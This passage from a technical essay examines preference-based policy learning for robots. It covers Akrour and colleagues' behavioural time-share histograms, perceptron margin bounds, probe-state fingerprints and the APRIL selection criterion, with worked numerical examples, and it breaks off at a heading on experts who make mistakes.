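A smaller $\varepsilon$ would separate more situations, but Akrour and colleagues name the resulting growth in clusters as the main limitation of their approach. The number of clusters grows roughly as $(1/\varepsilon)^{b}$, where $b$ is the number of independent ways the readings vary. If all ten of the robot's readings ran from 0 to 1 and varied freely, at most $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ cluster centres would fit at $\varepsilon = 0.45$. Halving $\varepsilon$ would raise the limit to $5^{10}$, almost ten million. But the robot found fewer than 1,000, presumably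 because its readings are far from independent, since a wall that triggers one sensor usually triggers its neighbours too.

A fine division takes more memory, and it can also make the expert's earlier feedback useless for scoring new policies. If $\varepsilon$ were so small that no two runs ever shared a cluster, every reading in a new run would fall into a new cluster with a weight of zero, so every new policy would score zero. The clusters have to be coarse enough for different runs to share them, but coarse clusters also merge situations that the expert might want to keep apart.

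### Nominal and effective dimension

Akrour and colleagues count a low-dimensional representation among the main components of policy learning. Yet a list describing their robot's behaviour could have more entries, and so a higher nominal dimension, than a list of its weights. The behavioural description can still have a lower effective dimension, and the perceptron, an old learning rule, helps explain why.

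For each comparison, let $z$ be the histogram of the preferred run minus that of the other run. The perceptron starts with $w = 0$ and adds $z$ to $w$ whenever $w$ fails to score the preferred run higher. Suppose some fixed weights $w^*$ would give the preferred run a lead of at least 1 in every comparison, and suppose no $z$ is longer than $R$. Each correction raises $\langle w, w^*\rangle$ by at least 1. It raises $\lVert w\rVert^2$ by at most $R^2$, because corrections happen only when $\langle w, z\rangle$ is zero or negative. After $M$ corrections,

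$$M \le \langle w, w^*\rangle \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert \le \sqrt{M}\,R\,\lVert w^*\rVert, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le R^2\lVert w^*\rVert^2.$$

This limit depends on the margin, which is the size of the lead relative to the lengths of the vectors. The number of features does not appear in it.

In the 2012 version of the histogram, Akrour and colleagues treat the shares of each run as adding up to 1, so $R^2$ is at most 2. The weights (−1.25, 1.25) have a squared length of 3.125, which limits the number of mistakes to 2 × 3.125 = 6.25. If the expert always prefers more time at the wall, and the runs in each pair differ as clearly as logs 1 and 2, the perceptron makes at most six mistakes, regardless of the number of clusters.

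The same calculation gives a very different result for the network weights in the previous section's wall example. Policies A and B turn in opposite directions at a wall dead ahead, but the squared distance between their weights is only 0.0008, so any linear utility that gives one of them a lead of 1 must have a squared length of at least 1,250. The squared distance between A and its reordered copy C is 11.84, which brings the limit to about 14,800 mistakes. With a limit that high, the margin doesn't help, and the nominal dimension determines how much the learner has to find out. For the 2011 robot, the learner has to cover 121 directions with a few dozen answers. Akrour and colleagues compared the performance of the two representations, not their margins, so this explanation of their result is plausible but hasn't been measured.

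Margins also explain why time shares suit preferences about what a robot does most of the time but work badly for rare, decisive events. Suppose two 2,000-step runs differ in a single step, in which one robot hits a person. The shares differ by 0.0005 in two clusters, so a lead of 1 requires weights with a squared length of at least two million. The expert finds this comparison easy, but a learner that keeps its weights small will score the two runs almost equally.

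Theoretical work on preferences now often limits the size of a utility instead of the number of features. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) assumes that the environment's transitions have a representation in a kernel space, a space of functions that can have infinitely many dimensions. Under its conditions, every policy's value function provably lies within a ball of fixed radius in that space. Its analysis also includes the inverse of the slope of the curve that turns differences in value into answer probabilities. For the Bradley–Terry curve, this inverse is 4 at a tie, 57 at a difference of 4 and about 22,000 at a difference of 10. Where the curve is that flat, the expert gives the same answer almost every time, so the answers contain hardly any information about the size of the difference. The perceptron argument does not account for this problem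 because it concerns only whether the order is right.

### Counts and averages in later work with preferences

In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) fit a linear Bradley–Terry utility to behavioural features much like those used in 2011. Their method, BRIDGE, first imitates expert demonstrations and then uses comparisons to improve the resulting policy. A program answered the comparisons according to the true reward, so the tests provide little evidence about human inconsistency.

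In one test, an agent moves through a 4×4 grid for ten steps with five possible actions. Macuglia and colleagues list several ways to describe its run, and state that a description should ideally have few features and a small upper limit on the vector's length. Recording every state and action in order takes 210 numbers, while counting how often each occurs takes 21. Despite this tenfold difference, the two descriptions have the same worst-case limit in the perceptron argument if the true reward depends only on the current state and action. This is because the ordered vectors are shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, and the weights, which now repeat ten times, are longer by the same factor. The ordered description could also represent a preference for arriving early.

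For tasks with continuous readings, BRIDGE averages each state and action variable over the run. This yields 12 features for Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target, and 113 for Ant, a four-legged walker. Going by their layer sizes, the policy networks have about 5,000 weights for Reacher and about 95,000 for Ant, so there are far fewer behavioural features than weights, unlike in the 2011 work.

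Averaging can cancel out large actions of opposite sign, which a histogram can keep separate. Reacher's reward penalises the squared size of the action to discourage violent movements, but an arm that jerks back and forth between torques of +1 and −1 has an average action of zero, like an arm at rest. A histogram with $\varepsilon = 0.45$ would put +1, −1 and 0 into three clusters, each of which could have its own weight. Macuglia and colleagues found that preference learning was slower and reached worse policies with the averages than with two hand-made features, the average squared distance to the target and the average squared action. They add that more comparisons could not be expected to close the gap entirely, since some different policies have the same averages.

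Behavioural descriptions also let Macuglia and colleagues narrow the search before asking for any comparisons. BRIDGE discards candidates that behave too differently from the policy it learned by imitation. In the grid, it kept 99.9% of candidates with 10 flawless demonstrations and 8% with 1,000. When a fifth of the demonstrated actions were random, it still kept 95% with 1,000 demonstrations.

### Actions on fixed probe states

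Histograms and averages have a drawback for the search. To learn how they change when a weight changes, the robot has to run again. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, describe a policy without running it. They feed a fixed set of $n$ probe states $\tilde s_1, \dots, \tilde s_n$ into the policy network and join the resulting outputs into one vector, the policy's fingerprint. A second network $V$ predicts the policy's return, the total reward it collects, from the fingerprint alone:

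$$\hat J(\theta) = V\big(\pi_\theta(\tilde s_1), \dots, \pi_\theta(\tilde s_n)\big).$$

Every step from the weights $\theta$ to the predicted return is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the prediction, without any new run. The probe states start as random noise, and gradient descent adjusts them together with $V$ until the policy's responses to them predict its return well.

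Harb and colleagues tested this on Cart Pole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright. They trained $V$ on randomly generated policies with returns of at most 30 out of a possible 100 and then improved new policies by following the gradient. For policies without a hidden layer, fingerprints and raw weights both led to returns of around 70. With a hidden layer, the raw weights failed, while fingerprints of 40 numbers, from 20 probe states, led to nearly optimal policies from every starting point. Redundancy would explain this pattern, because only the networks with a hidden layer have units to reorder. But these networks also have many more weights, about 200 instead of ten, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

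*Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022), which trains one network to produce the weights of others, uses fingerprints for this reason. Equivalent networks have identical fingerprints, and weight changes that don't alter the probed actions don't affect the gradient. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (2020) used all the policy weights as input and suggested that fingerprints might matter for non-linear policies.

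In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches. They compared the probe states to exam questions that a teacher learns to set and mark. They used 200 probe states for policies with about 70,000 weights. The fingerprint's length does not depend on the policy's architecture, so they could use a predictor trained on deep networks to train a linear policy. The linear policy reached a return of 345, compared with 360 for the best deep network in the training data.

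A policy's actions in very few probe states can be enough to reproduce its performance. In Swimmer, where a simulated worm has to move forward, Faccio and colleagues recorded an optimal policy's actions in three learned probe states and trained a new network to reproduce only those. The new network achieved a return of 355, against 364 for the original. Three states with two motor commands each make six numbers, so among networks that vary as smoothly as these, the effective dimension of good swimming is tiny compared with the 70,000 parameters. A two-legged walker needed at least 50 probe states for a return above 2,000, and Faccio and colleagues note that different policies may need different probe states.

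### Similar actions, different outcomes

Probe states remove redundancy but not non-smoothness, as the three policies at the wall show. A positive total means a right turn, and the policies' totals on three probe states are as follows.

| Probe state (left, right sensor) | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 0.5, 1 | −0.48 | −0.51 | −0.48 |

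A and C have the same fingerprint, as they should. But the fingerprints of A and B are only 0.06 apart, even though A and B can end up in different parts of a maze. Recording the turn itself, right or left, would separate A from B in the first probe state. However, the recorded turn stays constant until the total changes sign, so its gradient would be zero almost everywhere and fingerprints would lose their main advantage.

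In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) distinguish descriptions computed from a policy's own trajectories, such as its final state, from descriptions computed on probe states drawn from another source. Two policies that act similarly in each probe state can still produce very different trajectories, because small differences add up over many steps. A description based on trajectories includes these effects, but computing it requires running the policy.

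*Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) measures the similarity of policies by their actions in 1,000 states and uses a Gaussian process to predict their returns. A less smooth version of the process did slightly better, which fitted the researchers' intuition that returns can change quickly between policies trained by different algorithms. *Lever* (2026) also describes a policy by its consequences. It estimates the features that the policy will accumulate from each of a fixed set of reference states, and a trained predictor ranks policies by these estimates.

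Most of these methods use fingerprints or reference states to predict numerical returns. Pacchiano and colleagues instead guide the search by the distance between the behaviours of two policies, and *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) uses fingerprints for exploration. None of these methods learns from human comparisons, and preference learning seems to have made little or no use of probe states so far. Mathematically, it could use them, since the Bradley–Terry loss can replace the error in predicted return.

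The obstacle is probably the amount of data needed. Harb and colleagues used 1,000 linear policies with 100 runs each for Cart Pole, and 2,000 policies with 500 runs each for Swimmer. They used those runs both to find good probe states and to learn how to score the responses. With only a few dozen comparisons, a designer would have to fix the probe states in advance, for instance by sampling them from the robot's logs, and use the expert's answers only to fit the weights.

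## Searching over parameters while scoring behaviour

A robot needs a full set of network weights to turn sensor readings into motor commands, and it can't execute a list of time shares. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues therefore produced new policies by changing the weights and scored each policy by its behaviour. They named the method preference-based policy learning.

### The loop

The robot starts by demonstrating two policies, which the expert puts in order. The method then uses this ranking to find a third policy, and from there it repeats four steps:

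1. The robot runs the candidate policy in front of the expert and logs its sensor readings and motor commands.
2. The expert places this run in her ranking of all the runs so far.
3. The robot solves the maximum-margin ranking problem for the utility weights $w_t$. These give a utility $U_t(\mu) = \langle w_t, \mu\rangle$ for any list of time shares $\mu$.
4. The robot searches for the next candidate on its own. It makes seven mutants of its best policy by adding random noise to the network weights, runs each of them, and converts the logs into time shares. It keeps the policy with the best sum of utility and novelty and mutates that one in turn. After several generations, the survivor becomes the next candidate.

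Only the second step needs a person. The search is an evolution strategy, like the one Busa-Fekete and colleagues used, but it uses a learned score to choose which candidates to keep. The variance of the noise starts at 0.3, grows by a factor of 1.5 after an improvement and shrinks by about 10% after a failure, so four failures roughly undo the increase from one improvement.

Random policies tend to be dull and hard to rank, so Akrour and colleagues chose the first two demonstrations carefully. The first is the policy with the highest entropy, $-\sum_i \mu_i \log \mu_i$, which is large when the robot divides its time evenly among many sensorimotor states. The second is the policy that differs most from the first. In the robot experiments, this choice made little difference after the first few demonstrations.

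### Utility plus novelty

In the fourth step, the robot ranks policies by

$$F_t(\mu) = U_t(\mu) + \alpha_t E_t(\mu), \qquad E_t(\mu) = \min_{u}\, \Delta(\mu, \mu_u), \qquad \Delta(\mu,\mu') = \frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{a+c}\,\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

The novelty $E_t$ is the difference $\Delta$ between a policy and the most similar policy the expert has already seen. To compute $\Delta$, the robot counts the sensorimotor states that occur only in the first run ($a$), only in the second ($b$) and in both ($c$). Two runs through the same states have a difference of −1, and two runs with no state in common have a difference of at least 2. The time spent in each state doesn't affect $\Delta$.

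The novelty term rewards the robot for discovering new parts of the maze, since the states it finds there have a utility weight of zero.

The novelty weight $\alpha_t$ changes after every demonstration:

$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} \kappa\,\alpha_{t-1} & \text{if the new policy is an improvement,} \\ \kappa^{-1/p}\,\alpha_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \kappa > 1.$$

With $\kappa = 2$ and $p = 4$, for example, a success doubles the weight and a failure lowers it by 16%. The robot therefore explores more when it is doing well, an idea taken from evolution strategies, where frequent success suggests that the steps are too small. Akrour and colleagues define improvement slightly inconsistently. Their formula compares the new policy with the previous one, but their text requires it to beat every earlier policy.

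### Robot runs instead of gradients

With a gradient, the robot could change all its network weights $\theta$ at once in the direction that raises the utility fastest. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta U = \left(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} w.$$

The robot learns $w$ from the expert's rankings. But $\partial\mu/\partial\theta$, which describes how the robot's time shares change with each network weight, depends on the walls, the motors and any other robots nearby. Akrour and colleagues wanted a method that works without a simulator, so they could not compute this derivative.

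Even a perfect simulator would not make the time shares differentiable. A reading either belongs to a cluster or it doesn't, so in a run of 2,000 steps each share changes in jumps of 0.0005 and has a derivative of zero in between. The robot also can't easily work backwards from a desired behaviour to the network weights. Akrour and colleagues (2012) write that this would amount to inverting a model of the robot's environment.

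There is another way to get a gradient if the policy picks its actions at random, with probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[U(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,U(\tau) \sum_h \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\Big].$$

This formula needs the policy's derivatives but not the environment's. The 2011 method uses only deterministic policies, so it can't use the formula. Akrour and colleagues also pointed out in 2012 that the guarantees for such gradient methods assume that behaviour changes smoothly with the parameters.

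Mutation avoids derivatives, but it takes a lot of robot time. In the maze, each demonstration required 70 runs, with seven mutants in each of ten generations. The robot needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the exit. Two came from the initialisation, so the other 37 took about 2,600 runs. If a physical robot made ten steps per second, a run of 2,000 steps would last a little over three minutes, and the whole search would take six days. Noise increases the number of runs needed. In the simulated cancer treatment of 2012, Akrour and colleagues averaged each candidate's score over 11 runs.

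### Why mutation can work

The method can succeed only if the robot finds improvements among its mutants often enough. Akrour and colleagues prove that the robot does so in RiverSwim, the row of $N$ states in which $2^N$ policies produce only about $N$ behaviours.

Suppose the best policy so far turns back in state $\ell$, the first one marked "left", and a mutation flips each direction with probability $1/N$. The mutant gets further if the mutation flips the direction in state $\ell$ and leaves the $\ell - 1$ directions before it alone. The probability of this is

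$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{\ell-1} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{N-1} >\ \frac{1}{eN}.$$

The directions beyond state $\ell$ can change freely, so many different mutants count as the same improvement. The redundancy that makes a utility on parameters hard to learn therefore helps the search.

With 20 states, each mutant of the best policy has at least a 1 in 54 chance of getting further. The agent needs at most 19 improvements, which take on average about 1,030 mutants or fewer. A complete policy drawn at random has a 1 in $2^{19}$ (about 524,000) chance of reaching the right end. With 70 mutants of the best policy per demonstration, the chance that at least one gets further is 73% or more.

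The robot must also recognise the improvement. If the expert has compared runs that reached states 3 and 7, as in the earlier example, new candidates score as follows.

| Furthest state reached | Utility | Novelty | $F$ with $\alpha = 1$ | $F$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.51 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
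| 12 | 1 | −0.22 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Novelty distinguishes state 8 from state 7, which the utility can't do, but novelty also favours an agent that never leaves the first state, because neither earlier run looked like that. With $\alpha = 1$, this useless policy ranks above the one that reaches state 8. The order is right only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.73. The proof also requires a sufficiently small $\alpha$, and the adaptation rule lowers $\alpha$ after each failed demonstration.

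The bound does not extend to the robot's neural network. In RiverSwim, a mutation can change the direction in just one state. But a single network weight can affect the robot's actions in every situation, so a mutation that helps at one wall may do harm at another.

### The grid, the maze and the pair of robots

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks and averaged the results over 41 repetitions. They compared it with two simpler searches. Expert-only search learns no utility, so the expert judges every mutant. Novelty search ignores the expert's preferences and always demonstrates the policy that differs most from its nearest neighbours among the earlier ones.

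In the 4×4 grid, the robot had to get from the lower left corner to the upper right corner and stay there. The grid is small enough to score every distinguishable behaviour, so this task needs no mutants. Novelty search found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, and preference-based policy learning took about 30. Both are much faster than drawing policies at random, since only about one policy in 410 takes a shortest path to the corner and stays there. But nothing keeps novelty search near a good policy once it finds one. In the first 100 demonstrations, it found two optimal policies on average, while preference-based policy learning found about 25.

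In the maze, novelty search did worse than even expert-only search. A network with 121 weights can behave in a huge number of ways that are new but useless, and Akrour and colleagues suspect that novelty search doesn't scale to large policy spaces. Expert-only search needed 140 demonstrations to reach the exit, while preference-based policy learning needed 39 because its learned utility filtered out unpromising mutants before the expert saw them. This filtering took about 2,450 extra robot runs, or about 24 for each of the 101 demonstrations it saved.

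These figures count the runs that the expert watches, but she may need several comparisons to place each run in her ranking. If she finds the right place by repeatedly halving the list, ranking 39 runs takes up to 171 comparisons. Expert-only search takes about 140, one per mutant, to check whether it beats the best so far. In the maze, the method therefore saved viewing time but not necessarily comparisons. In the 2012 version, the expert judges only whether the new run is better than the best earlier one, so each new run needs one comparison.

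In the third task, two robots ran the same policy from random starting positions and were supposed to explore the arena together. A simulated expert counted the tiles that either robot explored while the two were less than 100 distance units apart. Under most policies the robots wander, so they are rarely close to each other. The learned utility reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold, with only 35 robot runs per demonstration. This reduction is large enough that there would probably still be a saving if we counted comparisons.

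### A utility fitted to the weights

For the maze, Akrour and colleagues also tested a version whose utility took the 121 network weights as input instead of the time shares, with everything else unchanged. This version learned very little and was no faster than expert-only search. They then compared the two utilities without the novelty term, to test the accuracy of the utility alone, and the one fitted to the weights again allowed very little learning.

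The experiment compares the inputs fairly, since the search and the expert were the same. However, both utilities were linear, which restricts a utility on network weights much more than one on time shares. Suppose the robot turns well when a certain weight is 0.5 and badly when it is 0 or 1. A linear utility can't represent this, because it can't peak between 0 and 1. It also has no maximum. If raising a weight improves the score, raising it further improves the score again, so ten generations of mutants can drift far from any policy the expert has judged. A linear utility on time shares favours extremes too, but the shares never exceed 1 and always come from a real run. The extreme is a robot that spends as much time as it can in good states, which is often what the expert wants.

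Akrour and colleagues didn't try a non-linear utility on the weights. Such a utility could have represented a peak at 0.5, and Brochu and colleagues used a Gaussian process to learn preferences over four parameters.

Later experiments with numerical returns suggest that a non-linear utility would have solved only part of the problem. Harb and colleagues used a non-linear predictor, but it still failed on raw weights once the policy had a hidden layer. Faccio and colleagues found that fingerprints helped even for fairly small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. But they report that earlier predictors learned efficiently from raw weights and failed only when there were many weights. A score based on weights is therefore possible in principle. However, these predictors learned from the return of every recorded episode, while the maze robot had a few dozen rankings.

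The simulated expert was perfectly consistent and declared a tie when two runs differed by less than 50 steps or 50 distance units. Real people make mistakes, which might affect the two utilities differently. The result also comes from one maze and one network size. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues wrote that parametric representations "might be ill-suited" to learning preferences, but dropped the "might" later in the same paper.

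### Reward networks and gradients

A follow-up by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, tried preference learning both in simulation and on the e-puck, a small physical robot. Most later methods still search over network weights and score behaviour, but they do both differently.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the usual loop of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training the policy on it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes the same separation of policy and reward model for language models. These methods use a neural network in place of the weighted time shares and gradient steps in place of mutants.

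Gradients became available because the policies sample their actions and the reward model scores every step, so reinforcement learning can estimate which actions lead to high scores. The 2011 utility would also have allowed this, since it is a sum of rewards for single steps. Akrour and colleagues noticed that $w$ assigns a value to each state, but they did not train the policy on those values. Standard reinforcement learning might still have struggled in the maze, since it usually assumes that the agent can tell different situations apart.

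Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, use a modern version of utility plus novelty. They train three policies, each with its own network, on one shared reward model $r_\phi$. One policy, the anchor, simply maximises this reward. Each of the others maximises

$$r_\phi(s,a) + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[R_i \ge 0.9\,R_{\text{ref}}]\,\log q_\psi(i \mid s).$$

Here $q_\psi$ is a classifier that predicts from a state which of the three policies produced it. The bonus $\log q_\psi(i \mid s)$ is zero when the classifier assigns probability 1 to policy $i$, and about −1.1 when it assigns equal probability to all three, so a policy gets a larger bonus for visiting states that the others rarely visit. The bonus applies only while the policy's total learned reward $R_i$ is at least 90% of the anchor's, $R_{\text{ref}}$. This condition replaces the changing $\alpha_t$ of 2011 and rules out the useless but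 novel policy in the RiverSwim table. After each round of feedback, the other two policies restart as copies of the anchor, much as the 2011 mutants started from the best policy so far.

The classifier compares current policies with each other, whereas the 2011 method compared a candidate with everything the expert had seen. The classifier also doesn't need clusters or any other hand-made description of behaviour.

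Driss and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher. When the teacher always answered correctly, *PB²* did about as well as QPA, a strong method that trains a single policy. When the teacher answered at random whenever two runs had returns within 10% of each other, a simulated two-legged walker reached a return of about 750 with *PB²* and about 400 with QPA. Results with very few comparisons were mixed. In a simple navigation task, the average return after four comparisons was −211 for *PB²* and −406 for QPA, but after ten comparisons QPA was slightly ahead. In a maze task, *PB²* had the lowest average of five methods after eight comparisons and the highest after 12, 16 and 20. Each average covers only five repetitions, and in many cases the repetitions varied widely.

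Reward networks usually need far more human judgements than the older methods. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a talk about the field, Akrour (2024) says they need 500 or more, which he calls unrealistic. He also points out that most of the research uses simulated users, as his own experiments of 2011 and 2012 did.

Some recent methods have returned to searching without a learned utility or without gradients. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) resembles expert-only search. It uses preferences to estimate only the sign of a difference in value, then uses these signs to choose a direction in which to change the policy. The method provably converges, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune every parameter of language models with billions of parameters. Many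 researchers had assumed that evolution strategies could not handle models this large. They report better results than established reinforcement learning methods on several measures, including stability and tolerance of delayed rewards.

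## Choosing which behaviour to show the human next

In the 2011 method, the robot chose its next demonstration by adding a novelty bonus to the fitted utility, and a hand-made rule set the size of the bonus. *APRIL*, the 2012 follow-up, replaces this sum with a single score that estimates how good the better of two runs will be, the new one or the best one the expert has already seen. According to Akrour and colleagues, the two methods differ only in how the robot trains itself between demonstrations.

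### Choosing a behaviour by its parameters

The robot learns something from a comparison only if the human's earlier answers don't already settle which run the human prefers. This depends on the behaviour in the two runs, because the utility is a function of behaviour. But the robot has to pick a policy by its network weights, and it can't calculate which weights would produce a given set of time shares.

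This problem didn't arise in earlier methods for choosing questions. Brochu and colleagues learned preferences over the same image settings they searched. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) studies product recommendation systems, and these can display the item they have chosen.

Noise makes the choice harder on a physical robot because runs of the same policy can differ. The robot may choose a policy because of one informative run and then show the expert an uninformative one. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by first generating a pool of runs, then selecting from it the runs they show the expert. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour and colleagues point out that a real robot would have to record every run in the pool beforehand.

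Like the 2011 method, APRIL therefore only works forwards, from network weights to time shares to a score. This is practical only if the score takes little computation.

### The expected utility of selection

Let $\mu^*$ be the time shares of the best run so far and $\mu$ those of a candidate run. Many weight vectors $w$ are consistent with all the expert's answers, and together they form the version space $W_t$. The 2011 method used only one of them, the maximum-margin solution. APRIL takes the whole set into account. For each $w$, the expert would pick whichever run has the higher utility, so the expected utility of her pick is

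$$\mathrm{EUS}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{w \in W_t}\big[\max(\langle w,\mu\rangle,\ \langle w,\mu^*\rangle)\big].$$

This is the **expected utility of selection**. The candidate splits the version space into two parts. In $W^+$ the candidate has the higher utility, and in $W^-$ the earlier run does. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probabilities of the two parts and $\bar w^+$ and $\bar w^-$ the average weight vectors within them, their centres of mass. Utility is linear in $w$, so the average utility of a run over each part equals its utility under the average weights:

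$$\mathrm{EUS}(\mu) = p^+\langle \bar w^+,\mu\rangle + p^-\langle \bar w^-,\mu^*\rangle.$$

A policy's score is the average of this quantity over its runs.

The formula favours the pair of runs expected to please the expert most. Viappiani and Boutilier showed that, under very general assumptions, this pair is also the best one for learning what she likes. The ideal criterion for learning is the expected posterior utility, which measures how good the robot's best available run will be, on average, after the expert answers. Suppose the robot would show runs $a$ and $b$, and that its best run would be $a'$ if the expert picked $a$ and $b'$ if she picked $b$. If it showed $a'$ and $b'$ instead, she could pick the better one for whatever utility she has, so her pick would be at least as good on average as the run the robot would have chosen from her answer about $a$ and $b$. The pair expected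 to please her most is therefore also a best pair for learning, provided she makes no mistakes.

The selection criterion takes much less computation than the posterior utility, because it needs only the two runs in a pair. To compute the posterior utility of that pair, a robot would have to solve two control problems, finding the best policy after each possible answer.

### Two approximations

Averaging over the version space is still intractable when there are hundreds of features. Akrour and colleagues therefore solve the maximum-margin ranking problem twice, once with the added constraint that the candidate beats the best run so far and once with the opposite constraint. The solutions, $w^+$ and $w^-$, replace the two centres of mass. The idea comes from earlier classification work, where the centre of the largest ball that fits inside a version space is close to the centre of mass if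 the dimension is not too high.

For the probabilities, they use the inverse of the objective value $F(w) = \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i$ at each solution. Without slack, $1/F$ is twice the squared margin, so a part of the version space with more room in it counts for more. The resulting approximate score is

$$\mathrm{AEUS}(\mu) = \frac{\langle w^+,\mu\rangle}{F(w^+)} + \frac{\langle w^-,\mu^*\rangle}{F(w^-)}.$$

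Each run takes two optimisation problems to score. In the cancer test, with 11 runs per candidate policy, each policy took 22.

### An unseen state

The two logs from earlier show how this score differs from the fitted utility. Log 1 had time shares of 0.6 on open floor and 0.4 at the wall, log 2 had 0.2 and 0.8, and the expert preferred log 2. If we add a third sensorimotor state that neither run visited, the best run so far, log 2, is $\mu^* = (0.2,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and the fitted weights are $(-1.25,\ 1.25,\ 0)$.

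The robot can show a run that spends even more time at the wall, $(0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0)$, or one that spends 40% of its time in the new state, $(0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.4)$. With $C = 100$, the calculation is as follows.

| | More wall: (0.1, 0.9, 0) | New state: (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted utility | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $w^+$, if the expert prefers the candidate | (−5, 5, 0) | (−2.29, 0.21, 2.08) |
| $F(w^+)$ | 25 | 4.82 |
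| Utility of the candidate under $w^+$ | 4 | 0.71 |
| $w^-$, if she prefers the earlier run | (−1.25, 1.25, 0) | (−0.625, 1.875, −1.25) |
| $F(w^-)$ | 126.6 | 2.73 |
| Utility of the earlier run under $w^-$ | 0.75 | 1.375 |
| Approximate score | 0.160 + 0.006 = 0.166 | 0.147 + 0.503 = 0.650 |

The first candidate differs from the best run in the same direction as log 2 differed from log 1. Every utility that fits the first answer also ranks this candidate above the best run, so the robot would learn nothing from asking about it. If the expert rejected it, she would contradict her first answer, and the slack needed to allow for this would raise $F(w^-)$ by 125.

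The first answer gives no evidence about the third state, so the robot can use small weights to fit the expert's answer to the second candidate, whichever it is. Most of the score, 0.503 out of 0.650, comes from the case where the expert rejects the new state. In that case the robot keeps its old run, but it has learned to avoid the new state and can be more confident that the wall is good.

The exact values are easy to compute in three dimensions, so we can check the approximation. If all consistent weight vectors of length 1 are equally likely, the expected utility of selection is 0.283 for more time at the wall and 0.304 for the new state. The new state again has the higher value, but only slightly. About 41% of the consistent utilities favour it over the best run, and the inverse objective values, rescaled to add up to 1, estimate this share at 36%.

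However, the formula in *APRIL* doesn't rescale the inverse objective values into proper probabilities. If it did, the two scores would be 3.46 and 1.13 and the order would be reversed, because the long vector $(-5,\ 5,\ 0)$ inflates the utility of the first candidate. The score gives the right order in this example only because the values, without rescaling, also penalise any comparison that one of the two answers would make hard to fit.

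### Tests with a simulated expert

Akrour and colleagues first tested the score without any policies. They drew a hidden utility and 1,000 random points in 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions. In each round, the method picked a point and a simulated expert compared it with the best one so far. The approximate score did nearly as well as an estimate of the exact criterion from 10,000 sampled weight vectors. Both became gradually worse in higher dimensions, the estimate because 10,000 samples cover a larger space more thinly. Their advantage over picking points at random also shrank as the dimension rose.

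A simple rule that picked points with one very large coordinate did surprisingly well in the early rounds, especially in low dimensions. The test only went up to 100 dimensions. In a talk the following year, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013) said that the behavioural descriptions they meet in practice have more than 1,000 dimensions.

Akrour and colleagues then tested the full method on the hill task, with 37 network weights, and the cancer task, with 397, repeating each 101 times. In the hill task, the simulated expert preferred the run in which the car reached the top sooner or, if neither run reached it, the one in which the car came closer. In the cancer task, the expert preferred the run with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months.

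APRIL's main competitor was inverse reinforcement learning, which found an optimal policy after seven iterations on average in the hill task and in the second iteration in the cancer task. APRIL caught up after 15 comparisons in both tasks. According to Sebag and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning had received the best of 1,000 trajectories as its demonstration, so 15 bits of feedback made up for a very good example. CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy, did not catch up within the number of demonstrations tested. Like the expert-only search of 2011, it learns no utility, so the expert has to judge every policy it tries.

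These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new way of choosing demonstrations. To test that, Sebag and colleagues also ran the 2011 method on the cancer task, and they report that APRIL improved on it significantly.

The behavioural features also have a weakness in the hill problem. A run ends when the car reaches the top, so the top never appears in the description. Akrour and colleagues suggest that the ideal reward would be negative in every other state. But the shares of time spent in each state add up to 1, so equal negative weights would give every run the same score, however long it took. The utility can only favour fast runs indirectly, through the positions and speeds at which the car spends its time.

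Both experts were programs that never made mistakes. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation loses the near-optimality guarantees of the exact criterion, and they left its convergence and robustness to wrong answers for later work.

### Experts who make mistakes

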